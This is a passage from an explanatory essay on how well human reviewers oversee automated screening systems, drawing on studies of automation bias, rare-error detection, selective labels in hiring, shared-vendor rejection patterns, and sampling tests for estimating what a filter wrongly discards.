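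The researchers measured gender balance by dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means women were underrepresented.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, taken from the list | 0.79 |
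| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Even among the candidates the AI proposed, recruiters contacted a more balanced group than its ranking would have given them, so they evidently did not just copy the AI. Balance also improved at each stage, from the people whose summaries they saw to those whose CVs they opened to those they contacted.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters corrected the AI, because recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The top of that list had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used it and averaged 0.70 over all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. So the two groups of vacancies probably differed before any recruiter got involved, and this could account for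 much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. Comparing 0.71 with the 0.79 for candidates that recruiters took from the list is safer, since both figures come from the same vacancies.

Several things may explain why these recruiters followed the AI less closely than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. They recruited for a living, they could choose nobody from the list, and they could search for people the software had not proposed. Jobindex also hides names, photos and gender in search results. The studies measured different outcomes, too. A better gender ratio doesn't show whether recruiters caught unsuitable candidates, and Jobindex doesn't know which of the people they contacted got the job.

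### The order of a list

A ranking can influence reviewers without recommending anything, because it puts some items at the top. When police search a fingerprint database, for example, the software compares a mark from a crime scene with the prints on file and returns the most similar ones in order. An examiner then compares each with the mark.

In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) changed that order in lists they sent to 23 qualified examiners. The lists looked like normal casework, and the examiners didn't know they were in a study. For each of 160 marks of medium or low quality, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out. The examiners had to compare every print on each list, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

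The examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches. A match's position in the list made no significant difference overall, with 26% missed at the top and 26% at the bottom. But examiners spent longest on a match when it was at the top, and quick comparisons were more often wrong. When they were quick, they were also more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top, but position hardly mattered when they were slow.

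Examiners wrongly declared a match fewer than 50 times. Those errors were concentrated at the top of the lists, even when the true match was further down. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the similarity scores that the software displays beside each print, but this had no comparable effect.

The examiners chose their own pace, so hurrying may not have caused the errors. Still, the pattern suggests that list order does most harm to reviewers who are short of time. The invented employer's recruiters read all 400 forwarded applications anyway, so the software could shuffle them first. The recruiters would lose only the ranking's hint about which applicants are stronger. Shuffling would be a mistake if they usually ran out of time before the end.

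### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss things because those things are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers searched a series of displays for a target, much as a baggage screener looks for a knife. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. No machine made suggestions in these experiments, so automation bias can't be the cause.

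A more accurate AI system can still let fewer errors through, even if the prevalence effect makes reviewers miss a larger share of them. With 1,000 displays and a target in half of them, observers who miss 7% overlook 35 targets. If only ten displays have a target and they miss 30%, they overlook three. But the reviewer contributes less, catching 70% of the errors instead of 93%. In the earlier hiring example, recruiters caught 80% of the errors they read whether 2% or 1% of verdicts were wrong. If the prevalence effect applies to them, that share would drop as the system improved, which would offset some of the benefit.

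Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in the session. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but readers may also have tried harder in the special session.

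Whether reviewers catch an error seems to depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that came up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that came up less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, recruiters might get good at catching a common error, such as a misread job title, and still miss a strange one that the system makes twice a year.

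People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that simple ways of making people look longer have mostly failed. Researchers have shown observers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at yet, made them wait before answering, and divided the display in half, but the low-prevalence effect persisted each time. Studies of adding a second observer have produced conflicting results.

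In one experiment, people's tendency to miss rare targets disappeared when they were asked which item looked most like a target instead of whether one was present. That question always produces a candidate, so someone must then decide whether it is a real target, and a later study found that the effect returned at that step. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback, a form of planted test, made people find more of the rare ones.

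All of this research concerns images or visual displays. Reading an insurance claim or a CV is different because the reviewer weighs several pieces of information and may not be looking for one thing in particular. People probably skim written material too when the last 200 verdicts were fine, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

Rare errors and automation bias probably reinforce each other in practice. When a system is nearly always right, reviewers seldom see an error and have good reason to trust it. In the experiments on mammograms and heart sounds, the AI was often wrong, so its mistakes should have been easier to catch than those of a good commercial product.

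### Attention over a long session

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from vigilance research may not apply to all review work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that observers in vigilance experiments watch for signals that appear briefly and vanish. In screening work, an image stays in view until the expert moves on, so a radiologist whose mind wanders can look again, an option that someone watching a radar screen may not have.

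At the invented employer, the limit therefore applies best to the supervisor who watches pass rates, especially if a warning disappears after a minute. Recruiters reading files may still get tired, but this should instead show up as reading less carefully or accepting the system's proposals more readily.

The heart-sound experiment offers a little evidence against a rapid decline, since unassisted accuracy held up over 40 recordings. But it was short and participants could take a break halfway through, so it doesn't show how accurate people are in the seventh hour of a working day. Fingerprint examiners spent less time on a matching print when the list had 20 candidates than when it had ten, although they made no more errors. People apparently ration their effort according to how much work they expect, even before they get tired.

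An employer could check its own records for a decline by comparing how often the same recruiter overrides the system in the morning and in the afternoon. The comparison is fair only if files arrive in random order. If recruiters work down a ranked list, the afternoon's applicants are weaker than the morning's, and a change in the override rate may only reflect that difference.

### Losing the ability to judge

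Reviewers who rarely judge anything without the machine may lose the skill that checking requires. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, looked for signs of this in interviews with 22 US recruiters who use generative AI at work. Some had become reluctant to read a whole résumé. One used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't understand, and said she would know far more if she had taken a course. A junior recruiter was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

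In the most worrying case for oversight, a recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written rubric to score applicants without reviewing it. Nobody had noticed that an item around seventh on the list did not belong there, and candidates were ranked inappropriately as a result. A recruiter who later checked a score against the rubric could have found it correct, because the mistake was in the rubric itself.

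The recruiters still tended to say they had the final authority. Surati and colleagues argue that generative AI influences hiring before the final decision, by defining the job, writing the interview criteria and summarising what candidates said. On this view, recruiters can believe that they decide even though the AI has already determined most of what they will look at.

Interviews are limited evidence of lost skill. The researchers had no measure of how well anyone judged applicants before or after adopting AI, and someone who no longer wants to read a résumé may still be able to. They also worded their question about deskilling to make it easier to admit, which may have encouraged participants to agree. Some participants had gained skills, including one who learned to write spreadsheet formulas from ChatGPT's explanations.

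That distinction between ability and use also appears in the heart-sound study. Over 40 recordings, physicians became less confident in their own verdicts but no less accurate. If the same thing happens at work, reviewers might stop relying on their judgement long before it deteriorates. Junior staff, by contrast, may never acquire that judgement. Bainbridge expected this of later generations of plant operators, and the interviews suggest it is at least a reasonable worry for recruiting.

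### Reviewers who ignore good advice

People do not always accept what a machine proposes. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasounds for a dangerously narrowed valve, with and without AI guidance. None of them consistently accepted the AI's recommendations. Those who accepted them more often generally improved more, and the improvement was statistically significant for two of the five. On a standard measure of how well the cardiologists told diseased from healthy patients, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, their average rose only from 0.865 to 0.883 with AI guidance, which could be due to chance.

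Other studies show signs of the same thing. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the physicians did worse than the AI, so they must have overruled some of its correct advice. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

Reviewers accept some bad suggestions and reject some good ones, and the balance varies with the task, the reviewer and what they have heard about the system. This makes the override rate a poor measure of oversight. If doctors at a hospital reject 10% of an AI's suggestions, they may be catching its errors or discarding good advice. The rate means little until somebody finds out which of the rejected suggestions were right.

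### Do explanations, accountability or training help?

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that the system has reasoned badly, but results are mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but note that the benefit depends on the type of explanation. They also note that one experiment found explanations more valuable when the task was difficult. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns that a plausible heatmap (a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image mattered) does not prevent over-reliance.

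What reviewers catch probably depends on whether they can check the system's explanation faster than they could redo the whole judgement. If a hiring system rejects a nurse for lacking a licence, the recruiter can look for the licence in the file. "Limited leadership potential" also sounds like a reason, but it gives the recruiter nothing to check and may just make the rejection more persuasive.

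None of these experiments varied what happened to someone who approved an error, so they don't directly test whether holding reviewers responsible for mistakes makes them try harder, as we would expect. The field studies offer some indirect evidence. The fingerprint examiners believed they were working on real cases, where mistakes could have professional consequences, yet list order still affected them. Jobindex recruiters had final responsibility for whom they contacted, and they improved on the AI's list.

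Effort is only part of the problem. The physicians who judged heart sounds first had done the work, but gave up correct answers because they had good reason to think the AI was more likely to be right. Punishing them would not have helped them recognize that the system was failing. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, researchers who studied clinicians working with biased AI also concluded that clinicians may not be a dependable safeguard against a flawed system. An accompanying editorial argued that time pressure is likely to worsen errors from automation bias.

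The evidence on training shows only that expertise sometimes helps. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Hiring experience made no difference among Wilson and colleagues' participants. In a study by Dell'Acqua that Kaya and Bogers describe, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using the better AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort.

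The heart-sound results suggest that reviewers may benefit less from general warnings about automation bias than from an up-to-date figure for how often the system is right, which they can't easily work out for themselves. A physician who is right 75% of the time will disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 27% of cases. If the AI starts getting everything wrong, they will disagree on 75%. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from about three to seven or eight, and few of the physicians realised what the increase meant.

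A computer could easily keep that count, as long as people record their own decision before they see the AI's. The thyroid review recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining both the cases where the AI helped and those where a correct initial decision became a wrong final one. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and suppliers are better placed than a busy doctor to spot such a change. Judging first did not make the physicians in their experiment more accurate, but it would give the hospital a way to detect that the AI had stopped working.

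## Who notices what the filter wrongly rejects?

A hospital can count how often its doctors disagree with an AI system because the doctors judge every case. The invented employer's recruiters can disagree only about the 400 applicants the system put forward. If they fail to spot a weak one, an interviewer may notice, or a manager may find out three months into the job. If the system rejects a strong applicant, the employer sees no sign of the mistake. The applicant goes to work somewhere else, and whoever got the job is probably good enough that nobody wonders about the other applicants.

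### Outcomes exist only for people who got through

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome that a system tries to predict, such as whether an applicant would do well in an interview. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem*. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses the common example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors check its results only for patients they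 chose for further testing.

People can learn very little about the rejected cases from the accepted ones. The employer knows that 300 of the 400 forwarded applications were good. All of the other 49,600 might be good, or none might be, so recall could be anywhere from 0.6% to 100%. The example assumed the 30% given earlier, but a real employer wouldn't know that number.

Retraining can make this worse. Suppose the system gives low scores to people returning from a long career break because few past employees had taken one. Recruiters never see these applicants, so next year's training data again contain no successful returners. The supplier tests the new version on people the old version let through, and it does well. It might even look more accurate while missing more good applicants. If it forwards only the 200 applicants who most resemble past employees and 170 are good, precision rises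 from 75% to 85% while recall falls from 30% to 17%. D'Amour (2025) describes the underlying difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the evaluation data come from the decision system that one is trying to improve.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how rejected applicants would have done from the results of similar applicants who were accepted. If an employer interviewed 10 of 100 returners and 3 were good, it might estimate that 27 of the other 90 would have been good. This assumes that the 10 were not chosen for some promising quality missing from the records, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses assumptions of this sort to get a single answer, but offers only partial answers where a judge may have seen something that the records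 leave out.

Human decision-makers often break the first assumption, that decisions depend only on recorded information, because they notice things they don't write down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second, that everyone has some chance of being selected, is rarely reasonable either, since people whom experts always reject never appear in the labelled data. Replacing recruiters with an automatic filter that has a fixed cut-off solves the first problem, because the filter uses only recorded information, but guarantees the second, because it rejects everyone below the cut-off.

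Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method that compares human decision-makers who differ in leniency. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the lenient judge's records contain evidence of how those defendants behave after release. A filter that applies the same cut-off to everyone provides no such comparison.

### When several employers use the same filter

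If one company rejects a good applicant, another may hire them, which limits the damage. This is less likely when both companies bought the same filter.

Suppose someone applies to four employers that each accept half of their applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance of four rejections is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If all four use one shared verdict, the chance is 50%.

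| Acceptances out of four | Independent verdicts | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 50% |
| One | 25% | 0% |
| Two | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three | 25% | 0% |
| Four | 6.25% | 50% |

Every employer accepts half of its applicants in both columns, so none could tell from its own records whether it shared a filter with the others. If a filter wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time, four independent filters will all reject that applicant in 0.16% of cases, while a shared filter will cause rejection at all four employers in 20% of cases.

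*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in real hiring data. The Stanford-led team obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 3,372,132 people, 4,197,168 applications, 1,746 positions and 156 employers.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database, so the model learned to find people who played like those employees. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers didn't see employers' final decisions, but they treat the lack of a recommendation as rejection because a position received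 about 2,400 applications on average, too many for people to read.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and found that, for every number of applications, being rejected everywhere was more common than chance would predict. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten.

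Some of this happened because employers shared a model. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and an applicant would get an identical score from each employer using the same model, whereas recruiters reading a CV separately would make separate mistakes. Few people in the data applied to two such employers, though, and reuse of the game results probably matters more. The company stored them for 330 days and applied them to later applications, so someone who played badly once could be judged on that result for most of a year.

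The excess doesn't show how many rejections were wrongful. Some people may be poor candidates for every job they apply to, and independent recruiters would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched the share expected by chance. But the researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicant quality.

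They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models, so no one was rejected for every job. But 84% of applicants in the data had applied to only one position. In a simulation where people applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

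### Comparing groups without knowing who was good

An employer can compare how often a filter accepts different groups without knowing whether any rejected applicant was good. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. If a system recommends 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants for a job, the ratio is 0.7.

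Researchers at pymetrics had applied the rule to all applications together and found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result that way: the system recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply the test to each job, and pooling jobs can hide large differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the numbers might be:

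| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80% | 50% |
| Finance | 30% | 60% |
| Both together | 55% | 55% |

When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions that failed for their group. In the paper, these are shares of applications, though Stanford HAI reports them as shares of applicants. Among the applicants themselves, 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one such position. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most selected group, almost 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

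In the real data, the many positions with small gaps probably diluted the few with large ones. Opposite disparities did not simply cancel out as they did in the warehouse example, since 82 positions failed the test for Black applicants and only four failed it for White applicants. The official worked example for New York City's law on hiring algorithms appears to pool data in much the same way.

The test can't identify which of the 41,000 applications deserved to go forward, and about 60% of applicants had not reported their race. It also can't detect errors that affect all the compared groups about equally. A filter that drops everyone with a career break would pass a test comparing racial groups if such breaks were equally common in each.

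### Rankings and matches

A filter at least produces a list of rejected applicants, but a ranking may leave no record that anyone was rejected. The person ranked 3,000th may stay in the database as "under review". No one decided against this applicant, so there is no decision to check and often no letter to send.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at the recruitment platform micro1, where some of the authors work. One vacancy for a junior engineer drew 34,493 applications. The researchers consider it unavoidable that recruiters use shortcuts at that volume, such as concentrating on people who passed an AI interview or had a high résumé score. About three quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, so many people dropped out before a recruiter could form a view of them.

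The AI interviews improved the precision of the shortlist. In the smaller experiment, 46% of candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview report passed a final interview with a person, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without one. The hiring managers met only shortlisted candidates, so the result doesn't show how many good applicants either group of recruiters overlooked.

Aka and colleagues checked people's LinkedIn profiles five months later, which is an easy way to get evidence about those left out. Of those who had failed the AI interview, 21% reported a new job, compared with 23% of those who had passed. Other employers may have seen little difference between the two groups. But finding a job also depends on how hard someone looks, and the researchers think completing the interview was mainly a sign of motivation.

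Matching hides even more from the person it affects. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, people the software doesn't propose for a vacancy may never learn that it existed. Someone the software proposes for a warehouse job may be pleased with it, without knowing that they were passed over for an office job they would have preferred and that it went to somebody with a similar CV. A suspect police identify through face recognition has a similar problem if nobody shows them the other faces that scored almost as high.

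### Letting some rejected applicants through

The most direct way for an employer to learn about rejected applicants is to let some of them through and see how they do. If it chooses them at random, it gets an unbiased picture of the people the system rejects, including kinds of applicant nobody thought to look for.

This takes many interviews when good applicants are rare. Of the 49,600 applications that recruiters don't read, 700 (1.4%) are good. If the employer gives 20 interview places a month to people drawn from this group, it will find a good applicant about once every three and a half months. The other interviews will mostly waste both sides' time, and 20 stronger applicants will lose their places each month. Finding so few good applicants also gives the employer only a rough estimate of what the filter misses.

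Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, propose a more selective algorithm that favours applicants whose prospects are most uncertain. Suppose it estimates that two people each have a 10% chance of being hired if interviewed. One resembles hundreds of past interviewees, so the true figure is probably between 8% and 12%. The other resembles very few, so it could be anywhere from 2% to 25%. The algorithm scores each person by the top of their range, so it picks the second. The interview result then narrows the range for similar applicants, and if they keep doing badly, the algorithm stops choosing them.

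The researchers tested this on 88,666 past applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company had rejected 95% at the résumé stage, and 90% of its interviews still did not lead to a hire.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
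| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The study itself faced selective labels, because the company's records held interview outcomes only for applicants its recruiters had chosen. Li and colleagues estimated how often each algorithm's picks would be hired by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled those picks. This assumes that recruiters didn't choose interviewees for qualities missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw only the online application. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been selecting for qualities missing from the data, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters would probably have done better.

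The exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard algorithm, although both did much better than the recruiters. No employer used either algorithm in the study, and both could learn only from applicants the company had interviewed. The study also measured quality by whether the company hired the applicant. If interviewers wrongly turn down people with unusual careers, the exploring algorithm will learn to stop selecting them for interviews. Because it doesn't choose applicants at random, its results don't give a simple estimate of how many good applicants the filter rejects.

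An employer that tries either approach should not tell interviewers which candidates the filter rejected, since that could easily influence their judgement. For much the same reason, Aka and colleagues kept their hiring managers from knowing how candidates had reached them. Outside hiring, a mistake may do too much harm to justify either approach. An unsuccessful interview wastes an hour or two, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to check its predictions.

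### Appeals

Applicants who appeal can give the employer information it doesn't have. If the filter rejects a nurse for lacking a licence, she knows whether she has one and can send a copy. If several nurses send copies in the same week, the filter probably has a fault that affects other applicants too.

Appeals also reveal outcomes only for a selected group, the people who choose to complain. Suppose the employer tells all 49,600 rejected applicants that they may appeal. If 5% of the 700 good applicants do so, along with 1% of everyone else, it gets 35 justified appeals and 489 others. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 44 hours. Even if reviewers recognise every justified appeal, they find only 5% of the wrongful rejections. In that case 6.7% of appeals succeed, although only 1.4% of all rejections were wrongful. If good applicants were less likely to appeal than the others,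 the success rate would instead be too low.

Confidence, free time and advice from someone who knows the system all affect who complains. The employer could make appeals easier, but applicants can use AI to write appeals as quickly as applications, and the reviewers would soon face another pile they can't read properly.

Appeals also work better against a filter than against a ranking. The nurse can disprove a stated reason, but someone ranked 3,000th would need to show they are better than people whose applications they can't see. Even then, all 400 places may be full, so accepting one person would mean dropping another.

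People who don't know that a system filtered them out can't appeal. They include Jobindex candidates whom the software never proposed, and applicants who heard nothing and assumed the job had gone to someone better. Telling people about each rejection would help with filters, but it is much harder with matching, because the company would have to notify almost everyone in its database about every vacancy.

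### Access for outside researchers

An outside researcher can see patterns that no applicant or employer could see alone. Nobody with records from a single company could have found that some people were rejected everywhere, and an applicant with four rejections can't tell whether they had bad luck or the employers all used the same filter.

Pymetrics agreed to give Bommasani and colleagues this access. The contract let the company review a paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not block publication. Few vendors have offered similar access, and the researchers worry that their critical findings may discourage others. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

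Giving researchers access to a vendor's data has drawbacks too. To find people whom a system rejected everywhere they applied, researchers must link each person's applications across employers, which creates a sensitive record even without names. The research is also slow. The data end in 2022 and the paper appeared in 2026, too late to help the applicants in it. Nor could the researchers learn from the vendor's files which rejected applicants would have been good hires, because the vendor didn't know.

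Researchers can test the language models that some recruiters use for screening without a vendor's cooperation. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions. They paired each résumé with a version that lacked required qualifications or had extra preferred ones, so one of the two was better by design. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better one 96% of the time, and many of the other models did worse. This method measures wrongful rejection without outcome data, but only when one applicant has everything the other has and more. It would not show whether a model penalizes a career break too heavily, because the researchers would first have to decide how much the break should count.

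## What can people learn from checking a sample?

The invented employer could learn a good deal about its rejected applicants by reading a small sample of their applications. Suppose recruiters draw 300 at random from the 49,600 that nobody opened. At five minutes each, reading them would take 25 of the recruiters' 600 hours. Since 700 of the unopened applications (1.4%) are good, the recruiters should find about four good ones in the sample.

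If they find four, the best estimate is that the pile contains about 660 good applicants. But chance could easily produce the same result if the true number were as low as 180 or as high as 1,700, so the employer can be 95% confident only that recall is between 15% and 62%. That range is wide, but it is much narrower than the 0.6% to 100% possible without a sample, and it shows that many good applicants are being missed.

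Checking a sample of applications works because recruiters can recognise a good application by reading it. If an employer could judge applicants only by interviewing them, it would have to interview everyone in the sample.

### How lawyers check a discarded pile

American lawyers have used this method for years. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. A large company may have millions, so its lawyers use search terms or software to pick out the likely ones. Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines the test as a random sample of all documents that the company plans neither to hand over nor to have anyone review.

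One such test took place in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a patent dispute about a fan worn around the neck. The companies disagreed about whether Deal Genius had handed over all its relevant emails. The law firm Sidley reports that a court-appointed special master worked with the companies on an order that required an elusion test. The discarded pile included documents that matched no search term and documents that Deal Genius's reviewers had read and judged irrelevant. According to the decision, available on FindLaw, the pile held 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones.

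That is a rate of 0.08%, which suggests about 490 relevant documents in the pile, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,550. Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many Deal Genius had already found. At the same elusion rate, recall would be about 95% if it had found 10,000 and about 50% if it had found 500.

Lawyers could measure recall directly by sampling the whole collection and counting how many of the relevant documents the software kept. But e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) explains that the sample must include about 400 relevant documents for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers must read about 40,000 documents to find 400. The sample of 383 that JD Supra describes for a collection of 100,000 would contain only about four relevant documents.

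ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that elusion tests can overestimate recall when lawyers rely on them alone, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and as irrelevant. The estimate is too high if some of the documents counted as found are not relevant, or if reviewers marked relevant documents as irrelevant and the test leaves those documents out of its sample.

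### When a sample finds nothing

A sample of the items that a good filter discards will often contain no good ones. The unsampled items may still include some, and a short calculation shows how many there could be.

Let p be the share of discarded items that are good. One random check finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and n checks all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

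(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 random checks of a pile find nothing good, up to about 1% of the pile could still be good. *Missing data as data* credits this estimate, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

That may be a small share of the pile but a large share of the good items. Suppose a filter keeps 1,500 good items and discards a million others:

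| Checks, all clean | Good items the pile could still hold | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 13% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 83% |
| 38,000 | 79 | 95% |

These are upper limits on the losses, and the filter may have lost nothing. But showing that recall is at least 95% takes about 38,000 clean checks, which would take one person about 20 months at five minutes each. Exposing a bad filter takes far less work. The employer's sample of 300 had about a 1% chance of containing no good applications.

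Choosing more cleverly which items to check can reduce the work only so far. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that the number of checks must grow in proportion to the size of the pile divided by the number of losses one wants to rule out. Suppose 79 good items are hidden at random among a million discarded ones. Until a checker opens one of the 79, the results are the same as if the pile held none, so they give no clue about where to look next. By the paper's formula, a method that passes such a pile at most 5% of the time, and a pile with no good items at least 90% of the time, must open nearly 11,000 items on average. Even the best possible method could therefore avoid at most about 70% of the 38,000 checks.

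The guarantee holds only if people settle on the filter before they see the results. Suppose the recruiters' sample of discarded applications includes four good applicants with career breaks, and the supplier changes the filter to accept them. The old sample now appears free of mistakes, but only because the supplier used it to correct the filter. The employer needs a new sample to test the new version.

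Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also assume that the checker recognises every good item, which is optimistic. A checker who recognises two out of three could check 3,000 items and find no good ones while the pile held 1,500, and recall could then be 50% instead of 60%. The prevalence effect probably makes this worse, because good items are rare in a discarded pile. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers that when a trial reports no side effects, they should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

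### Samples of what a language model rejected

A recent dispute over legal software shows how much the results of a sample check depend on who reads the sample. The law firm Redgrave compared a language-model tool with an older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from the US opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant. The language model had found 88% of those, and the older tool 64%. Because these percentages were based on only 73 documents, the ranges of uncertainty were wide, at 78% to 94% for the language model and 52% to 75% for the older tool.

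Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the comparison was unfair. Junior lawyers made the final decision on documents that the older tool found, but not on those that the language model found. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When Cormack and Grossman gave the junior lawyers the final decision in both cases, recall was 64% for the older tool and 59.5% for the language model. Without the junior lawyers, recall was 97% for the older tool and 88% for the language model, although the older tool had by then put forward about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman favour a third method, which they developed earlier, but their point about the lawyers doesn't depend on it.

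The expert's verdicts are also open to dispute. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which two professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 60% to 81%. A sample therefore measures how well a filter agrees with a particular reader. If two recruiters disagree about what a good application looks like, they will get different recall figures for the same filter.

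Researchers who use language models to screen papers for literature reviews have also started to check the rejects. For *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a model sorted 2,245 records and kept 178. Two of the researchers independently checked all 178 and a random 10% of the 2,067 rejects, without seeing the model's labels. They found one wrongly rejected record and reported 99.1% recall on the records they checked.

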